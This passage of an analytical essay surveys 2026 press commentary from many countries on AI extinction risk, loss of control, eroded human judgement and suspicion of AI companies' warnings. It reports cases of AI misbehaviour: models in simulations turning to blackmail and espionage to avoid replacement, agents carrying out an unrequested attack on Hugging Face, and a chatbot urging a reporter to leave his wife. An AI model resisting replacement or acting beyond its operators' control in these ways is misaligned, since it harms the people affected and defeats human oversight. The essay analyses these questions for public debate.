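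In Saudi Arabia, Okaz's *الذكاء الاصطناعي... من يملك زر الإيقاف؟* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence... who holds the off switch?") makes the same point in general terms. The columnist describes a highly efficient system with a badly specified goal, wide permissions and no supervisor able to stop it. Such a system could harm people without hating them, simply because its calculations leave out their safety. In *AI*, a September column for the Saudi newspaper Arab News, Rafizadeh likewise says that AI would not need emotions or consciousness to be dangerous, and calls the most extreme scenarios speculative.

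The Argentine column *¡Despertemos! La amenaza existencial de la IA es real* (Infobae, 2026) ("Let's wake up! The existential threat from AI is real") reverses Zeng's view, arguing that AI is dangerous because it lacks consciousness. It argues that people destroy anthills to build motorways but have a moral conscience that sometimes restrains them, whereas a mechanism without consciousness could not care whether people suffer.

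Zeng and the Infobae columnist disagree about what a superintelligence would be like, but both assume that only a conscious being can have morality. Zeng therefore hopes that a conscious machine could become good, while the columnist, who expects no conscience from machines, wants people to stop building stronger ones. If a system without consciousness can reliably act on human values, both are wrong to make morality depend on consciousness.

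Part of the disagreement may come from vocabulary. The essay on Chinese scientists suggests that when Zhang warns of "subjective consciousness" (*zhuguan yishi*), he probably means long-term goals, situational awareness and strategic planning. A 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote lists "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of risk but elsewhere uses "consciousness" for something like efficient learning. An English-speaking reader could easily mistake a warning about scheming for a claim about inner experience.

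That explanation fits Zhang and Huang better than Zeng, whose remedy relies on real empathy. But even Zeng does not always assume that a machine needs a mind to be dangerous. In his slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he considers machines that seem intelligent but are not, and that may still be very risky.

### Calls to slow down or stop

In *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (roughly, "'AI will become uncontrollable': developers begin to brake"), TV Asahi's New York bureau chief, 親松 (2026), accepts the loss-of-control argument and focuses on why nobody acts on it. No company can safely slow down unless its competitors do, and the United States fears that China would overtake it. 親松 still wants people to slow down now to buy time, and argues that whether AI surpasses people matters less than how far they can learn to cooperate before they lose control of it.

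The Infobae columnist goes further and calls for citizens everywhere to press for a simultaneous worldwide halt. The columnist cites simulations from 2025 in which 16 models from five companies resorted to blackmail and espionage to avoid replacement. Two models blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, but the scenarios left them few other ways to avoid replacement, so the rate is a poor guide to their behavior in ordinary use. The columnist also cites July's attack on Hugging Face, which is stronger evidence because it was a real incident.

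The halt would let companies compete horizontally, as the columnist calls it, by making existing AI more useful, but not vertically, by building more powerful systems. Democracies would hire the best experts to look for secret projects and would press dictatorships to cooperate. The columnist admits that monitoring is an unsolved problem and hopes that every country will eventually become democratic. Because the plan depends on this long-term change, it offers little for the five or ten years the columnist allows for adaptation.

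Lee cares less about pace, arguing that AI's speed is not a problem if people can control it. Lee therefore proposes making companies answerable for control and coordinating between countries. Examples include a "kill switch" for immediate shutdown and a supervisor modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weakness of a kill switch is that it works only if people can control AI, or if engineers can make it controllable. Lee also mentions the emergency AI hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up at their summit on September 24, and calls it an achievement even if it is only declaratory. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it does not slow AI development.

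South Korean concern predates September. In June, Kyunghyang Shinmun's *AI 강력 규제하고, 개발 속도도 늦추자는 앤트로픽의 경고* ("Anthropic's warning: regulate AI strongly and slow its development too") responded to earlier statements from Anthropic, including one by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro that the world should consider slowing AI development. The editorial board discussed shrinking employment and teenagers who talk only to chatbots, then machines that improve themselves beyond control, and mentioned *The Terminator*. It called for a law requiring that a model's safety be verified before release. The board saw present harms and loss of control as stages of one problem, whereas many Western critics think the two compete for attention.

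Other writers accept that extinction is possible but attribute the danger to human conduct. *LA IA sin frenos* ("AI without brakes"), a column in Guatemala's Prensa Libre, lists ways it could happen: attacks on power, water and banking networks, synthetic pathogens, and faked evidence of an incoming nuclear strike. It concludes that the danger is "not AI" but the people who control it, blinded by competition. *هل يقضي الذكاء الاصطناعي على البشر؟* (2026) ("Will AI wipe out humans?"), in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, raises the possibility that the AI race is a greater danger than AI itself. In Mexico, Expansión's *¿La IA puede destruir la humanidad?* (2026) ("Can AI destroy humanity?") answers yes and says the central danger is the lack of a clear and worthy purpose. It compares AI to a genie in a bottle, whose effects depend on who uses it and why.

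These claims work better as parts of the argument than as alternatives to it. The race explains why developers might build a system before they can control it. Purpose matters while people still direct the system, but a good purpose does not help if the system does not follow it. The Expansión columnist concedes this by adding that people must also be able to keep the system under control.

### Keeping the precaution without the prediction

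In September, The Indian Express published *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* by Sridharan, a corporate adviser who sees no empirical way to calculate the probability of extinction from an intelligence that does not yet exist. Sridharan still supports caution, arguing that "rejecting the prediction does not require rejecting the precaution". Caution would only slow progress somewhat if the warnings are wrong, while without it people may discover too late that the warnings were right.

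Sridharan rejects both a blanket freeze and blind acceleration, and wants regulators to ask whether outsiders can evaluate a system, whether they can detect failures before these spread, whether access can be withdrawn and whether a human can stop it. This approach is sensible for measures that impose little burden, but less helpful for more burdensome ones. A government choosing between a month's delay and a decade's has to judge how likely the danger is, and Sridharan rejects the only available estimates without offering others.

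The Indian Express' own editorial, *Let AI safety catch up*, also treats the risk as real and calls the companies' motives "beside the point". It suggests requiring companies to give outside evaluators the access that Amodei and Altman had offered voluntarily. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) takes a similar approach. It supports a slowdown, arguing that the risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain, and says that readers need not fear extinction to agree.

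The Okaz columnist puts the same principle more sharply, arguing that uncertainty does not justify gambling, and asks who gave a handful of companies the right to decide how much risk humanity bears. Shareholders can take the profits, but the losses would also fall on people who never agreed to the experiment. This objection holds even if the probability of harm is low, because imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if the harm never happens. The remedies that follow from it are independent oversight, tests that outsiders can verify, accountability for incidents, and agreements not to hand fateful decisions to systems whose limits nobody understands.

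Writing in the Financial Express in September, Inder Gopal, a research professor at the Indian Institute of Science, finds another danger more disturbing than rogue AI agents. He fairly reports the doubts about rogue agents. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, notes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the agents to talented but unsupervised children. Gopal replies that the agents did not always obey, according to the evaluation group METR.

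Anthropic had just published 38 cases of misuse it had thwarted, including five that involved harmful biological agents. In one, someone used AI to help with research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Anthropic's safety filter blocked the requests, the person sent them to a competitor.

This danger does not depend on the divergence premise, because an AI that obeys the wrong person is enough to cause it. Slowing frontier development would also do nothing about models already in use. Gopal therefore asks for common rules on AI and weapons, and for a global agreement to test and certify frontier models before release. The chikungunya case is especially good evidence that cooperation is needed, since one company's filter only moved the problem to another company. But it is evidence of a risk of mass death, which is much less severe than extinction.

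### Two ways of denying the argument

Edesess (2026), in *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’*, denies both divergence and loss of control. China Daily's Asian site published the column in January. Michael Edesess is a mathematician and economist, and an adjunct associate professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He objects to people who leap from disturbing chatbot stories to extinction. His main example is the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for Roose, then urged him to leave his wife.

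Edesess explains that a language model learns which words are likely to follow others. The chatbot's training text included romance novels, so a question about dark desires produced the kind of language found in them. The chatbot did what its designers built it to do, and calling it misaligned implies agency it does not have.

Edesess is right that such stories cannot establish a risk of extinction. But the chatbot did "what it was designed to do" only in the sense that it produced likely text, which its training rewarded. It did not do what Microsoft wanted. Researchers call this gap misalignment, and it can occur without the chatbot having secret feelings. An explanation after the fact also does not show that the behaviour was predictable, since by Edesess' own account Microsoft could not tell Roose why it happened.

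Events have also weakened LeCun's case. In January he was discussing chatbots that produced alarming sentences, but by July agents were carrying out attacks that nobody had asked for. Even if he is right that those agents did what their makers programmed them to do, that is no longer reassuring.

American sceptics use a different argument. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the claim that AI could "destroy humanity" becomes much more plausible when "destroy" is replaced with "save". AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine. This argument accepts that AI can be dangerous and weighs the benefits against the dangers, whereas Edesess tries to show that the alarming behaviour was never a warning sign.

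Fang Shimin (2026), a well-known Chinese science writer, fears loss of control even though he thinks present AI has no real intelligence. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("Just how dangerous will AI be?"), published in his own newsletter, he says that anyone who expects AI to become superintelligent and exterminate people has read too much science fiction. But AI can now write code, including its own, and he warns that if companies let models rewrite themselves without human judgement, the process could escape control as biological evolution does, with disastrous results.

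Fang's position is consistent because loss of control does not require superintelligence. People often cannot stop a virus, which has no intelligence. Zhang's remark about rudimentary machines suggests the same conclusion. If Fang and Zhang are right, showing that AI is stupid in some respects is not enough to dismiss the danger.

### Surrendered judgement

For Sridharan, the "bigger risk" is that people may gradually give up their ability to decide but "remain responsible for decisions we no longer truly make". A human who approves a system's recommendations without understanding them, or without time to intervene, has no real control over it.

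Western researchers already include this in the doomsday story, though Sridharan presents it as an alternative. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Forbes BiH's *Kako će izgledati sudnji dan kada vještačka inteligencija odluči da uništi ljude* ("What doomsday will look like when AI decides to destroy people") reports a scenario described by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which society hands AI decisions about power grids, financial markets and defence until it can no longer switch the systems off without collapsing. The article also describes "enfeeblement", in which people leave work to AI for decades and lose the ability to build, maintain or repair the systems they depend on.

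Surrendered judgement is an alternative to loss of control only if people could still stop the system if they decided to. In Russell's case they could not, at least not without intolerable consequences, so it is a slower form of loss of control. It requires neither a hostile goal nor a machine that resists shutdown. Sridharan's version is also a form of loss of control, as the proposed remedies confirm, since Amodei's side also wants audits, withdrawal of access and a working means of stopping the system.

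South Korea's OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까* ("AI beyond human intelligence: will we end up like cattle in a feedlot?") combines the two routes. The writer starts from the announcement in November that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a proof that even the mathematician who led the project reportedly could not fully follow. The writer argues that people are losing the habit of deep thought while AI grows more capable, and that they may end up like cattle, whose date of slaughter depends on share prices and the economic cycle, parts of a financial system that nobody could explain to them.

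Despite its title, a second Saudi column, Okaz's *هل سيقضي الذكاء الاصطناعي على البشرية؟* ("Will AI destroy humanity?"), expresses concern about students who hand in essays they did not think through and managers who approve advice they cannot assess. A 2025 study of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University provides some support, finding that those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. As the columnist acknowledges, the study relied on self-reports and did not show that AI caused the decline. Wang Meihua (2026), in *如果AI代替我们来思考* ("If AI thinks for us"), makes a similar complaint in the overseas edition of People's Daily and compares taking ready-made answers to eating bread that someone else has chewed.

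People who surrender their judgement to AI could still switch the system off, but they have lost a skill. That is a harm in its own right, and in this commentary it competes with loss of control for attention. The Okaz writer wants better education and clear responsibility, and explicitly does not want innovation slowed. Verónica Malo Guzmán's fear is closer to this one. Writing in Mexico, she says in *De ustedes* (2026) that humanity's end would be the humiliation of remaining here after becoming irrelevant.

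The Chilean column *Somos los neandertales* ("We are the Neanderthals", El Mostrador, 2026) argues that a superior intelligence would not need to force anyone, because a suggestion would be enough. When its arguments are better than any objection people can make, refusing will look like a whim. People could still press the button, but they would no longer trust their own reasons for pressing it. The columnist adds that intelligence does not settle which ends are worth pursuing, so a brilliant case for abolishing democracy might still be wrong. This also counts against Zeng's hope for a machine with its own morality, because its judgement, however good, would not be ours.

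Slowing frontier development gives people more time to prevent a sudden loss of control, but institutions can still become dependent on existing models. The halt proposed by the Infobae columnist would even encourage this dependence, because companies would be free to compete by finding more uses for existing AI.

### What the writers add and what they repeat

Placing the writers on the premises shows where they part company. "Open" in the table means that the writer takes no clear position.

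| Writer | Capability | Divergence | Control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, China | Accepts, adds consciousness | Accepts | Accepts | Slow down; AI with its own morality |
| 親松, Japan | Accepts | Open | Accepts | Slow down |
| Lee, South Korea | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Control matters more than speed |
| Infobae, Argentina | Accepts | Accepts, blames lack of conscience | Accepts | Worldwide halt |
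| El Mostrador, Chile | Accepts | Accepts | Changes: people obey willingly | Pauses, limits, audits |
| Prensa Libre, Guatemala | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Blames the racers; would not switch AI off |
| Okaz (off-switch column), Saudi Arabia | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Independent oversight |
| Sridharan, India | Open | Accepts | Accepts, by a slower route | Testing, no freeze |
| Gopal, India | Open | Puts human misuse first | Partly accepts | Certification before release |
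| Fang, China | Denies | Open | Accepts | Open |
| Edesess, Hong Kong | Open | Denies | Denies | Focus on realistic risks |

Only Edesess rejects the control premise. The writers disagree far more about what to do, and only four of the eleven want to slow or halt development outright. The eleven are not a representative sample of opinion, because editors who find the warning silly may not print a column about it. Some writers criticize the people who issue the warnings. In *¿Todos vamos a morir en manos de la IA?* ("Are we all going to die at the hands of AI?"), the Argentine writer Muro (2026) says that each extinction warning also advertises the product.

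Much of the material is borrowed. AFPBB News' *アンソロピックCEO、AI開発の減速呼びかけ アルトマン氏とマスク氏も同意* (2026) carried Amodei's appeal in Japanese the morning after he published it, and most of the autumn columns name him, Coxon or both. The evidence comes from American laboratories, and self-improvement is the mechanism in nearly every account. Even the more philosophical images spread between countries. In Mexico, Crónica's *La segunda especie inteligente* (2026) ("The second intelligent species") compared humanity to the Neanderthals two weeks before El Mostrador did, and the comparison has long circulated in English.

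The additions mostly concern who bears the risk and who gets to judge it. Western writers also ask about consent, but the question matters differently for countries with no vote in Washington and no frontier laboratory to regulate. Gopal describes India as downstream of risk assessments that it "did not perform, cannot audit, and did not consent to". The Crónica columnist asks who will own the gains if the machines work well. Zebadúa Alva (2026), in *La IA y el fin de la humanidad* ("AI and the end of humanity"), links human extinction with the disappearance of supposedly universal values and rights.

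To address the complaint, Gopal also proposes that India's AI Safety Institute, or a similar body, run its own tests for dangerous capabilities in models, including attacks on the country's digital payment system and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) in regional languages. A laboratory that tests mainly in English could easily miss a failure that appears in Tamil or Bengali.

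## AI warnings as a bid for power

Some commentators focus less on AI itself than on what the people warning about it might gain. This suspicion predates the autumn of 2026. Seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines* (2026) asked who benefits from loud corporate calls for regulation.

Commentators who see AI warnings as a bid for power make three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that companies may warn about AI to sell it, because a product that could end the world sounds worth buying or investing in. The second is that companies may warn about AI to obtain rules that shut out their rivals. The third is that states may define AI risk in whatever way helps them lead AI governance. A person can believe any one of these claims without the others, and none of them establishes whether AI is dangerous.

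### Fear as a sales pitch

A Brazilian communications strategist argues in Exame's *Seria o AIpocalipse uma grande campanha de marketing?* (2026) ("Could the AIpocalypse be one big marketing campaign?") that warnings about AI help sell it. The strategist says people would distrust a car if its maker admitted that it might decide by itself where to take the driver, but when an AI executive admits something similar, they are fascinated and imagine what such a machine could do for their company. The strategist thinks the fear raised by these warnings speeds up adoption, while fraud, bias and copyright drop out of the discussion.

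In Chile, El Mostrador's *¿El apocalipsis sirve para vender la IA?* (2026) ("Does the apocalypse help to sell AI?") extends the claim to investors, arguing that an extraordinary technology justifies an extraordinary valuation and that regulation gives executives an excuse when profits are slow to arrive. It compares the warnings to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they would read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and planes and banks kept working. That may be because the danger was exaggerated or because the repairs worked, and someone who predicted disaster can claim to have been right either way. But the claim that warnings help to sell AI is just as hard to disprove, because a critic can treat a warning as advertising and silence as a cover-up.

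*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column in Singapore's The Straits Times, recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it without any disaster. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted companies such as Apple and Amazon because it could find unknown flaws in operating systems. The columnist suspects that this warning is also marketing, but calls Anthropic's evidence "unsettling". The two cases differ because outsiders can check whether a software flaw exists, whereas the warning about GPT-2 was a forecast of what people would do with it.

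There is also some evidence that fear is poor marketing for AI. In *«Вы ничего не решаете»* (2026) ("You decide nothing"), Mikhail Karpov of the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI cites polls in which half of American adults feel more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% feel more excited than concerned. Seven in ten would oppose a data centre near their home, while 53% would oppose a nuclear power station. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion. These figures count against the idea that warnings win over the public. They are weaker evidence about investors, and they don't show that the warnings caused the hostility, since people also object to higher electricity bills.

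Karpov returned to the subject in September, in *«Молодых все реже нанимают»* ("They hire the young less and less"), and pointed to decisions that cost money, including Altman's promise not to list OpenAI on the stock market in 2026 and Coxon's forfeiture of his shares. Coxon's loss is not evidence of good faith by the executives he accused, and Altman's promise is ambiguous. According to *«Конец света близок»* (2026) ("The end of the world is near"), on the Russian site Ukraina.ru, the delay spares OpenAI from publishing a prospectus when it spent $34 billion in a year and had revenue of $13 billion. Anthropic, meanwhile, went ahead with its own listing.

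### Rules that shut out rivals

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, and the second claim, regulatory capture, depends on this. If an audit costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. El Mostrador's columnist compares the large company to Goliath, who can live with the regulator, and the small ones to hundreds of Davids, who may not survive.

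*Yapay zekâ korkusunun sebebi tekel talebi* ("The reason for the fear of AI is the demand for a monopoly"; Altınok, 2026), published in the pro-government Turkish daily Sabah, explains AI warnings entirely as a bid for power. Melih Altınok compares them to the pandemic, when, Altınok says, frightened people accepted absurd bans and the rich got richer. Altınok argues that limits on AI would hurt the leading companies far more than ordinary users, so companies that ask for limits must be trying to have the market regulated in their favour. This follows only if the rules would hurt their rivals even more, since asking for limits that hurt the leading companies most would be a sign of sincerity.

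The Ukraina.ru writer objects to laws that treat any model above a certain amount of computing power as risky, arguing that large companies can pay hundreds of lawyers to comply, while the law would brand talented engineers in a basement as potential terrorists. The example is weak, because most models that anyone could build in a basement would fall below such a threshold. The argument is stronger for large open models, which anyone can download and run. The writer fears that American lobbying could outlaw China's DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, and that Russia's Sber, which has also published its models, would suffer too.

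*Тревога за человечество стала самым ликвидным активом на рынке ИИ* (2026) ("Anxiety for humanity has become the most liquid asset on the AI market"), published in the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, draws a more careful comparison with trade policy. The European Union's REACH regulation restricts harmful chemicals in imported goods, officially to protect health and the environment, but it also kept out producers who could not afford certification. Customs officers cannot stop an AI model at the border, and sanctions work mainly on chips, so safety standards are the obvious barrier left, and whoever writes them decides whose products comply.

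The Vzglyad writer also thinks that public warnings give companies some legal protection, because a firm that asked for rules will look better in court after an accident. But the warnings could also hurt the firm's case by proving that it knew of the danger. The REACH comparison is more persuasive, but a rule that shuts out foreign producers can still protect people from a poison. The writer concedes that the incidents are real and that sincere worry, national rivalry and business competition can all play a part, but concludes that calculation outweighs sincerity.

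Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* applies the argument to India. If rules raise the barriers for start-ups, a country behind the United States and China may have to rely on foreign platforms. It also suggests that slower progress at the frontier might give India time to become an alternative supplier. Latecomers are hurt by rules that require expensive certification from everyone, but helped by rules that slow only the leaders. Amodei's plan would slow the leaders less than it may seem, since he wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

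The plan also led four paying chatbot users to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, alleging that the companies had formed a cartel to slow AI development. As Karpov explains, Amodei himself acknowledges that coordination would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law. The plaintiffs do not name any release that the companies delayed, so their complaint shows the opportunity for collusion better than it shows harm. Their lawyer accepts that AI might kill everyone, but doesn't think competitors should settle safety questions by private agreement.

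Some critics suspect the companies of the opposite aim, avoiding regulation. El Mostrador's *Por qué las grandes compañías de IA quieren que les tengamos miedo* (2026) ("Why the big AI companies want us to fear them"), a Spanish version of a BBC article, reports the view that frightening the public keeps regulators away, because only the companies then seem able to handle the technology. A company could want weak rules for itself and strict ones for others, but a critic should say which rules the warning is meant to produce, because otherwise any government response will seem to confirm the suspicion.

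### Dong Ting on the power to define risk

Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, extends the suspicion to states. The column appeared in China Daily in September 2025, and the Inquirer in the Philippines reprinted it. Dong Ting starts from a puzzle. Scientists and officials agree at conference after conference that AI may threaten human survival, then go back to competing. Dong's explanation has five steps:

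1. Governments can usually identify a danger before they decide how to manage it. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and fallout, and climate change has measurable indicators.
2. AI risk has no agreed measure. Nobody can convince everyone that the greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination, a superintelligent takeover or something else.
3. Whoever gets a definition accepted as scientific consensus therefore gains power over markets, technical standards and the direction of the technology.
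4. States and companies choose definitions that suit them, then work out the threats and the rules from there.
5. Warnings therefore do little for cooperation, because defining the risk has itself become a form of competition.

Dong's American example is the focus on "existential risks" from "frontier models", which makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, building on its experience in regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good" that a few nations should not monopolise. Companies also frame safety in ways that favour them. Anthropic, for example, promotes "constitutional AI", a method of training models on written principles, and claims special expertise in it.

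Dong says that safeguards and technical research remain essential however people define the risk, and does not conclude that the danger is imaginary. Dong wants "competitive governance laboratories" that test different systems of rules in practice, rather than one worldwide agreement.

The second step is partly right. Investigators have established a good deal about July's attack on Hugging Face, including that about 700 agents joined it, yet LeCun and Amodei still disagree about what it shows. But a missing measure cannot be the main reason cooperation fails, because governments also struggle to cooperate on climate change, which they can measure. 親松's explanation, that nobody can safely slow down alone, is simpler and applies even if everyone agrees about the danger.

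Dong's American example also fits less well now. The companies still talk about existential risk, but Trump calls AI takeover a hoax, and Karpov notes that Washington and Beijing rejected Amodei's idea on the same day. Dong could reply that denial now suits Washington better, but if both warning of extinction and denying it count as self-interested definitions, we cannot use the theory to predict which one a government will choose.

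Dong treats China more gently than its rivals. In the column, Dong says that China's definition challenges Western dominance, but mostly explains it in China's own terms, as serving humanity's common interests. Applying the argument evenly means also asking what China gains. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Preventing an AI-designed pandemic would qualify. That is a reason for countries to share the work, but it doesn't show who should run the institutions.

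China Daily's editorial *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025) presented China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. Two weeks later, a commentary in the same newspaper acknowledged that people had read the public-good language as setting China apart from the United States, and that it would be naive to expect Washington to accept a global coordination centre in China.

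The editorial's headline also calls AI itself a public good. Dong's claim that AI safety is a public good is an argument for restraint, whereas the headline's claim is an argument for spreading the technology. Most AI is not a public good in the economists' sense, because companies can refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay, although open models come closer. By switching between the two claims, China can present itself as both a guardian of safety and a supplier to countries that want AI.

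Even so, Chinese interest in AI safety is more than a diplomatic tactic. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, it began with the worries of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Internationally connected policy specialists later built the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly to give China a body that could join the global discussion. Safety remained secondary to economic growth.

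Dong has a professional interest too. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy carries the column on its website and includes a chapter by Dong in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Dong argues that each profession tells the story about risk that makes its work more valuable. By that reasoning, specialists in international governance benefit if AI safety is a matter for negotiation. The loose system Dong recommends also resembles the multipolar governance the column attributes to China. None of this makes Dong's argument wrong, just as owning shares doesn't make Amodei wrong.

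### Suspect motives, real danger

In *The men building AI want us to fear it* (2026), published by the Indian news site Newslaundry, Samrat X and Manoj Sharma describe three camps: people who think AI may kill everyone, people who think its makers are fooling everyone, and people who don't know. They propose a fourth camp, which accepts that the first two may both be right. In this view, AI executives may be calling for a slower pace for selfish reasons, but dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

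The main objection to inferring that a warning is false because the speaker benefits from it is that the importance of the motive depends on what AI companies would have said if there were no danger. Suppose a reader puts the chance of serious danger at 10%. If the companies would warn just as readily about a harmless product, the figure should stay at 10%. If they would be twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, it should rise to about 18%. It should fall only if they would be more likely to warn about a harmless product than a dangerous one. That is possible, because firms with harmful products have often kept quiet, but the critics would have to show it.

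Suspicion is therefore usually a reason to look for other evidence. Samrat X and Sharma cite academic researchers and quote Hinton, who left Google in 2023. He called a 10% chance of extinction "not an unreasonable estimate", while admitting that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. They overstate their case by describing a broad consensus among leading researchers and executives, since LeCun and Marcus disagree. But they need only show that some informed people without an AI company to promote also find the danger plausible.

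Exame's strategist and El Mostrador's columnist both accept this objection. The strategist neither trusts the big technology companies nor denies the dangers, and asks for independent inspection and rules written outside the laboratories. The Ukraina.ru writer, however, concludes from the companies' finances that no machine uprising is coming. OpenAI's losses may explain why Altman would exaggerate, but they are not evidence about what the agents can do.

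The column *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer "dominar o mundo"* ("Dario Amodei defends moderation in AI, but his crowd wants to 'rule the world'"), in the Brazilian magazine Veja, takes the danger of AI seriously but suspects the people who warn of it of wanting the power themselves. Its evidence is hearsay, a claim by the physicist Max Tegmark about what Anthropic employees say after a few drinks. The column also borrows a comparison from Britain's The Spectator, in which AI executives are like sixteenth-century alchemists and the rest of us are peasants who cannot check whether they can make gold. The public's inability to check what executives claim is a good reason to want outside evaluators, whatever the executives' motives.

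### The same suspicion in the West

Western critics on the left and right make the same accusations. On the right, The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* draws on the economist George Stigler's argument that established firms benefit from regulation. It cites Philip Morris's support for a tobacco law that restricted the marketing newcomers needed. On the left, Ahmadzai's *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) accuses corporations of creating a panic to invite rules that protect existing power.

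Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) ("Panic makes profits grow") summarises a Jacobin article by Richard Seymour, who calls extinction warnings "criti-hype", criticism that inflates the importance of what it criticises. He adds that the warnings justify the AI race, because companies that consider themselves careful can say they must stay ahead of reckless ones. In Portugal, Diário de Notícias' *Como alguns em Silicon Valley vendem o apocalipse para ocultar a realidade* ("How some in Silicon Valley sell the apocalypse to hide reality") also argues that the warnings both help companies sell AI and shut out competitors.

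Neither Exame's strategist nor El Mostrador's columnist discusses any particular harm to Brazil or Chile, so their columns could easily have appeared in a Western newspaper. The Indian, Russian and Turkish writers differ from most Western critics about who is harmed. The American Conservative's columnist worries about consumers and start-ups, and Seymour about more urgent harms from AI. Mint's explainer focuses on India's dependence, while Ukraina.ru's writer worries about Sber, and Altınok about competition rules that favour a cartel "against the rest of the world".

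That concern is hard to reconcile with the column's approving quotes from Trump and Vance, whom Altınok credits with seeing through the companies. Trump rejects a slowdown because he wants the United States to win the AI race, and a Turkish developer could be just as dependent on American AI after an American victory as under rules that Anthropic helped write.

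## Development and security in the Chinese press

Writers in China's party press usually deny that anyone has to choose between speed and safety in AI, whereas Amodei wants governments to give up some speed for safety and Trump refuses. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a "thousand-li horse", a legendary mount that covers about 500 kilometres in a day. Two days later, a commentator for Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, explained the image in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the thousand-li horse of AI run both fast and steadily").

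### Fast and steady

The commentator attributes the speed of AI development to domestic innovation, strong industry and the many uses for AI, and its steadiness to rules that keep AI serving people. They argue that development needs both, because it stagnates without speed and becomes reckless without steadiness. They add that clear rules help companies invest more confidently, because companies then know what the law allows.

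In Entman's terms, the problems in this frame are that AI can harm people and that a country can fall behind in building it. The causes are that rules lag behind the technology and that foreign governments put up technological barriers, which the commentator says widen gaps between countries and add to the risk. The remedies are self-reliance, regulation that varies with the risk, and international cooperation, including 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

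This argument makes sense for many ordinary harms. A hospital is more likely to buy an AI system if it knows who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. But the commentator doesn't explain what should happen when the two goals conflict, for example when a laboratory builds a stronger model that nobody yet knows how to test.

Zhang Hongshi (2026), head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, comes closer to an answer in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed up building a safe and controllable system of AI development"), published in People's Daily on 1 December. Zhang writes that the ability to prevent harm should develop in step with AI itself. Like Zhou Bowen's rule, this could require a slowdown, but Zhang doesn't draw that conclusion.

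The party press expresses this frame in a few set phrases. One is "coordinating development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*), a general policy slogan that officials apply far beyond AI. It means that officials should pursue both goals and that the leadership decides how to balance them.

Zhang's article gives "controllable" (*kekong*) a fairly concrete meaning. Companies would build safety requirements into a model's development, testing, deployment and retirement. The riskiest systems would have close monitoring, audit logs and people ready to step in as a last resort, and officials would hold emergency drills. Zhang also names loss of control and malicious misuse as threats to public safety.

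But Chinese technology policy also uses *kekong* in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", which means that no foreign supplier can cut China off. A system built entirely from Chinese chips and software could meet that standard and still run a model that nobody can stop. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* links the two ideas by presenting "strength at home", including domestic chips, as the foundation of AI governance.

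Xi's foreign-policy slogan, a "community with a shared future for humanity", extends the frame to other countries. *Make AI governance a new ‘intersection’ for global cooperation*, a spring 2026 editorial in Global Times, borrows the American columnist Thomas Friedman's image of two men in a cave who, with a laptop, the latest AI models and a satellite connection, could attack any society's critical infrastructure. The editorial insists that this is not alarmism. It argues that every country should help write the rules because a regulatory gap in one can endanger all the others.

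Governments responded to the shared danger of nuclear weapons by trying to keep them in few hands. People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026), written for foreign readers, contrasts treating AI like nuclear weapons, which calls for strict control, with treating it like nuclear energy, whose risks people can manage while sharing the benefits. It favors the more open approach. However, governments also license and inspect nuclear reactors before they start operating, so the comparison with nuclear energy supports more control over AI releases than the article suggests.

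### What *anquan* does to a translation

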